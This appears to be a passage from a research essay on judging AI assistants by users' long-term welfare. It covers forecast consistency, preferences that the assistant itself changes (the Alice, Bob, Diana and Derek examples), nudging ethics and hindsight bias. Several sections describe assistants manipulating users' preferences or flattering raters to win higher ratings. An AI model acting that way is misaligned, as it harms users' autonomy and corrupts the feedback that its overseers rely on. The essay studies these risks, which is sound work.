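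AI progress has been difficult to predict. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, before the end of the year, and it did. This also makes it difficult to forecast a model's effects in 2029, which partly depend on which other models people will be using by then.

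### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Evaluators can find some mistakes in long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a model's users will be lonelier in two years and a 50% chance that they won't be, at least one figure must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turns such contradictions into a score. It treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market and calculates the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee whatever happens. For an event with forecast a and its opposite with forecast b, the market rules lead to a guaranteed profit of

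−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a and b add up to 1, the profit is zero. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, it is about 0.0102. The researchers count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so this forecaster narrowly fails.

The score is stricter about probabilities close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 50% and 45% add up to 95% instead of 100%, as do forecasts of 2% and 93%, but the first pair gives a profit of 0.0025 and passes, while the second gives 0.016 and fails. This makes sense for rare harms, where the difference between 2% and 7% may matter much more than that between 50% and 55%.

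A similar check can apply to conditional forecasts. If there is a 50% chance that a company will launch a model, and a 40% chance of harm if it does, the chance of both a launch and resulting harm must be 20%. A forecaster who gives 35% has misunderstood at least one of the questions. Checks like this could help find the confusion about conditional questions that Alexander describes.

However, a forecaster can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who gives harm a 1% chance and no harm a 99% chance passes the basic check, and so does someone who reverses the figures. A forecaster can also pass by answering 50% to both, without having learned anything about the model. Passing the check is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy, although failing it does prove that something is wrong.

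Consistency is therefore a surrogate for accuracy, and it can fail in the same way satisfaction did. A forecaster trained only to be consistent can learn to give answers that agree with each other without becoming more accurate. Developers would need to keep scoring it on questions whose outcomes are known.

### Accuracy over years

There is much less evidence about forecasts several years ahead. AI systems only recently caught up with professional forecasters, so the current generation's five-year forecasts can't be scored yet. Testing current models on past events is a poor substitute, because their training data may include the results.

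Older human forecasts could provide a longer record, but many are difficult to score. Open Philanthropy, a funder that examined such forecasts, cites a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the prediction's accuracy depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other older forecasts were precise enough to judge.

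A forecast that an assistant will be "good for users in the long run" has the same fault. An evaluator could instead ask whether, after three years, people randomly assigned to model A will score at least 0.1 standard deviations higher on a particular loneliness questionnaire than people assigned to model B. If someone ran the experiment, anyone could then score forecasts on that question.

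## Users whose preferences change during the window

People who have used an assistant for three years may no longer want what they wanted at the start, and the assistant may be the reason. Their later judgement draws on more experience, but the assistant has also helped to shape them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might have soothed her health worries until she was happy to eat badly. Alice now approves of this, though she would have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

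### A model in which the AI can change the user

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. The world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the user evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the user, with probability

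T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The same person can give the same event two different scores, so the evaluator has to decide which one counts.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score each step as follows:

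| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts three times. If it always does nothing, Bob never changes and the total is 3 × 10 = 30 by any of his preferences. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the total depends on which Bob does the scoring:

initial preferences: 3 × (−100) = −300

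preferences at each moment: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

final preferences: 3 × 100 = 300

Doing nothing is best by Bob's initial preferences, while showing him conspiracy theories is best by the other two standards. Mixing the two actions does no better by any of the three.

With preferences at each moment, the verdict also depends on the horizon. Over H steps, influencing Bob pays if

−100 + 100(H − 1) > 10H,

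which is true from the third step onward. If natural Bob hated conspiracy theories ten times as much, influence would still pay from the thirteenth step, because his objection counts only once. Final preferences favor influence even over a single step, by 100 to 10.

Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar to the final standard, since raters judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery or air of authority has already influenced them. A longer window doesn't remove this problem, and it gives the system more time to change the rater. In the shopping experiments, the customer's requirement stayed fixed, so a hindsight rating could add information without this risk.

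One could defend the second standard by arguing that if influenced Bob really enjoys the theories that much, his enjoyment outweighs the initial objection. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can compare and add up the two Bobs' scores. Natural Bob could also exaggerate his objection to protect himself, and influenced Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in response.

### Eight standards and a personal trainer

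Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, but in her case influence seems welcome. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Any standard that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

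A third example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He has not pursued it, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would dislike the life. The table shows what eight standards recommend when Bob starts in his natural state, Diana starts tired, and the AI acts at least three times.

| Standard | Whose preferences count | Influence Bob and Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
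|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final | The user's at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial | The user's at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the AI | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | No | No |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
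| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have | No | No |

ParetoUD allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the user would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. Tired Diana rates three nudges at −300 and inaction at 30, which is enough to block the nudges. Apart from the privileged standard, which depends on the designers' choice, only the constrained standard and ParetoUD protect both Bob and Derek. Both also block the change that Diana would later welcome.

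ParetoUD does permit some influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard for people whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. Their deliberately simple examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would.

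The comparison with inaction is also hard to apply. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI systems inevitably help form preferences and that no design is neutral. A chatbot has to answer in some tone and mention some options first, so it has no obvious equivalent of doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and recommend extra caution where the baseline is unclear. Kanwal and Tran instead want developers to govern how preferences change, so that the changes are grounded in knowledge, free of manipulation and acceptable to the user on reflection.

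### Asking users later

Governments face a similar problem with nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows how this test can fail when the nudge changes people's values. He imagines two people whom the government nudges to adopt a child, and gives the value they place on each life:

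| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a government nudges someone who did not want a child into having one, and the parent is later glad of it. The nudge passes a test based on later approval, even though the government pushed the person toward a goal they did not have. Similarly, if a companion app makes people more attached to it, their later gratitude does not show that the attachment was good for them.

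Asking both before and after would not reveal the unhappy parent's loss, because they prefer parenthood to the alternative throughout. Yet adopting leaves them with a life they value at 12 instead of one they would have continued to value at 120.

Pettigrew's solution is to weigh the person's present and future values together. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth

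happy parent: ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free

unhappy parent: ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120.

Under his test, a nudge is legitimate if such a weighted total favors it both before and after. The test rejects the nudge for the unhappy parent but still approves it for the happy parent, whose case made the original test look too permissive.

The weights hardly affect the result for the happy parent, because becoming a parent is the better choice once the future self gets a little over 3% of the weight. That may be reasonable for love of a child, but it would be dangerous with an AI that can intensify what people want, because even a small weight would justify the change if the AI made the later self enthusiastic enough. Pettigrew allows people to give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, which would exclude some of these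 cases but not a harmless obsession.

*As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) points out that after a life-changing decision, people might be happy whichever way they went. Asking them later whether they approve then gives an adviser no reason to favor one option.

Tracking users' repeated choices has the same weakness. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated choices may not be independent evidence of what the user wanted.

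Not all preferences change quickly, however. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers may have encouraged people to agree with them, and views about an assistant's manners may be more stable than views about politics or relationships. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss every later judgement as a product of the system's influence.

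### What people would endorse on reflection

Thaler and Sunstein's full test is more demanding than a follow-up survey. As Pettigrew describes it, we should imagine the person with all the relevant evidence, as much time as they need and no errors in reasoning. Even after being influenced, Bob might reject his theories if he learned that they were false.

Nobody can put users in that position, so an evaluator has to guess what they would say, and the guess can depend on disputed views about rationality. Pettigrew gives the example of nudging someone to raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. If they care little about their retired self, whether they would approve on reflection depends on whether we count that as an error to remove. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, raises a deeper problem. Behavioral economics has found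 that people have no stable ranking of their options, so there may be no "purified" preferences to uncover.

Another approach is to examine how the change happened. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, want AI to follow legitimate changes in people's moral reasoning and ignore those caused by inattention or bias. They found it hard to tell the two kinds of change apart for an individual, even with records of the person's choices over time, because the records did not include the person's reasons. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which can change people's views while letting them judge for themselves.

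An evaluator can check whether the AI told the truth and whether the user knew what it was trying to do. These checks could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores cannot do. But true statements can still mislead, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists how to distinguish genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more a system can shape preferences, the more its evaluators need evidence besides engagement, including measures of well-being and whether the change can be undone. Researchers could partly test whether it can be undone by pausing people's access for a few weeks and then asking about their preferences again. If the new preferences faded, that would suggest they depended on continued exposure. Preferences that lasted could reflect either learning or successful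 manipulation.

### Fixing the standard in advance

Choosing the evaluation date in advance does not settle whether to use users' earlier or later preferences, because a survey on that date still records the later ones.

Using the preferences people had at the start avoids this, but can keep them from outgrowing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences over the long term may encourage the patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, judging the AI by those preferences would favor showing him more theories and drawing him back if he lost interest. Asking him for his preferences again every month might not help, because the AI's influence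 would lead him to ask for more theories.

Developers can also let old preferences fade. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives older preference data exponentially less weight, and reports that it handles drifting preferences better than standard DPO. If the weight fell by 10% each week (an invented figure), Alice's request for healthy food would have about 12% of its original weight after 20 weeks. That makes sense if she changed her mind for her own reasons, but if the assistant talked her out of it, the method would treat the preference the assistant produced as new evidence of what she wants.

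It would help to ask Alice at the start whether the assistant should refuse even if she later insists, or only remind her of her request. Her answer would not bind her forever, but it would show how she wanted the assistant to handle a conflict she could already foresee.

### Is a long window paternalistic?

Judging an assistant by users' long-term interests can give developers a reason to override what users ask for now. Whether Alice eats fast food tonight is her decision, and a company that trains its assistant to improve her health may have replaced her goals with its own. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, and many wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

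A short window also favors some of Alice's preferences over others. It puts what she wants tonight, when she is hungry, ahead of what she wanted when she asked for help and what she will want when she lives with the consequences. An assistant that maximizes tonight's rating may also influence her, for instance by telling her that one more burger won't matter, and a short window doesn't count the later effects of that influence.

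This reply shows that a short window isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify every use of a long one. Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalism, which steers people toward better ways of reaching goals they already have, from ends paternalism, which gives them goals that someone else considers better. Training a shopping assistant not to lie about a television serves the customer's own goal, but training an assistant to make Alice care more about her health than she ever has requires a much stronger justification.

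A company can measure a late outcome without having the assistant control it. If the company found that users' health had worsened, it could make the assistant more honest about food while still letting it place any order users confirmed. This would respect most of the users' choices, although the company would have decided that health was worth measuring.

### Luck and hindsight bias

Even if a user's preferences never change, a later judgement of the advice may be less fair, because good advice can turn out badly by chance. Suppose assistant A's career advice works out for 70% of users and assistant B's for 60%. If we compare one user of each, B looks better 18% of the time, A looks better 28% of the time, and the rest are ties. With 1,000 users of each, B would almost never come out ahead. An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by comparing many similar cases, but an individual user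 has only one career to judge by.

Hindsight bias, which makes a known failure look predictable, doesn't average out, because it pushes many people's judgements in the same direction. Suppose an assistant can recommend a safe option worth +2 or a risky one that brings +5 with 80% probability and −5 otherwise. The risky option is better on average:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.

But if users who lose believe the assistant should have seen it coming, they may rate the advice at −15 instead of −5. The average rating is then

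0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−15) = 1,

so training on these ratings would teach the assistant to recommend the safe option, which is worse for users.

Luck mattered little in the shopping experiments, where the products' features were already fixed, but it matters much more for advice about investments, jobs or relationships. An evaluator of such advice could record the outcome and separately ask reviewers who do not know it to judge the advice from the information available at the time. The reviewers would avoid hindsight bias, and the outcomes across many users could reveal risks the reviewers had missed.
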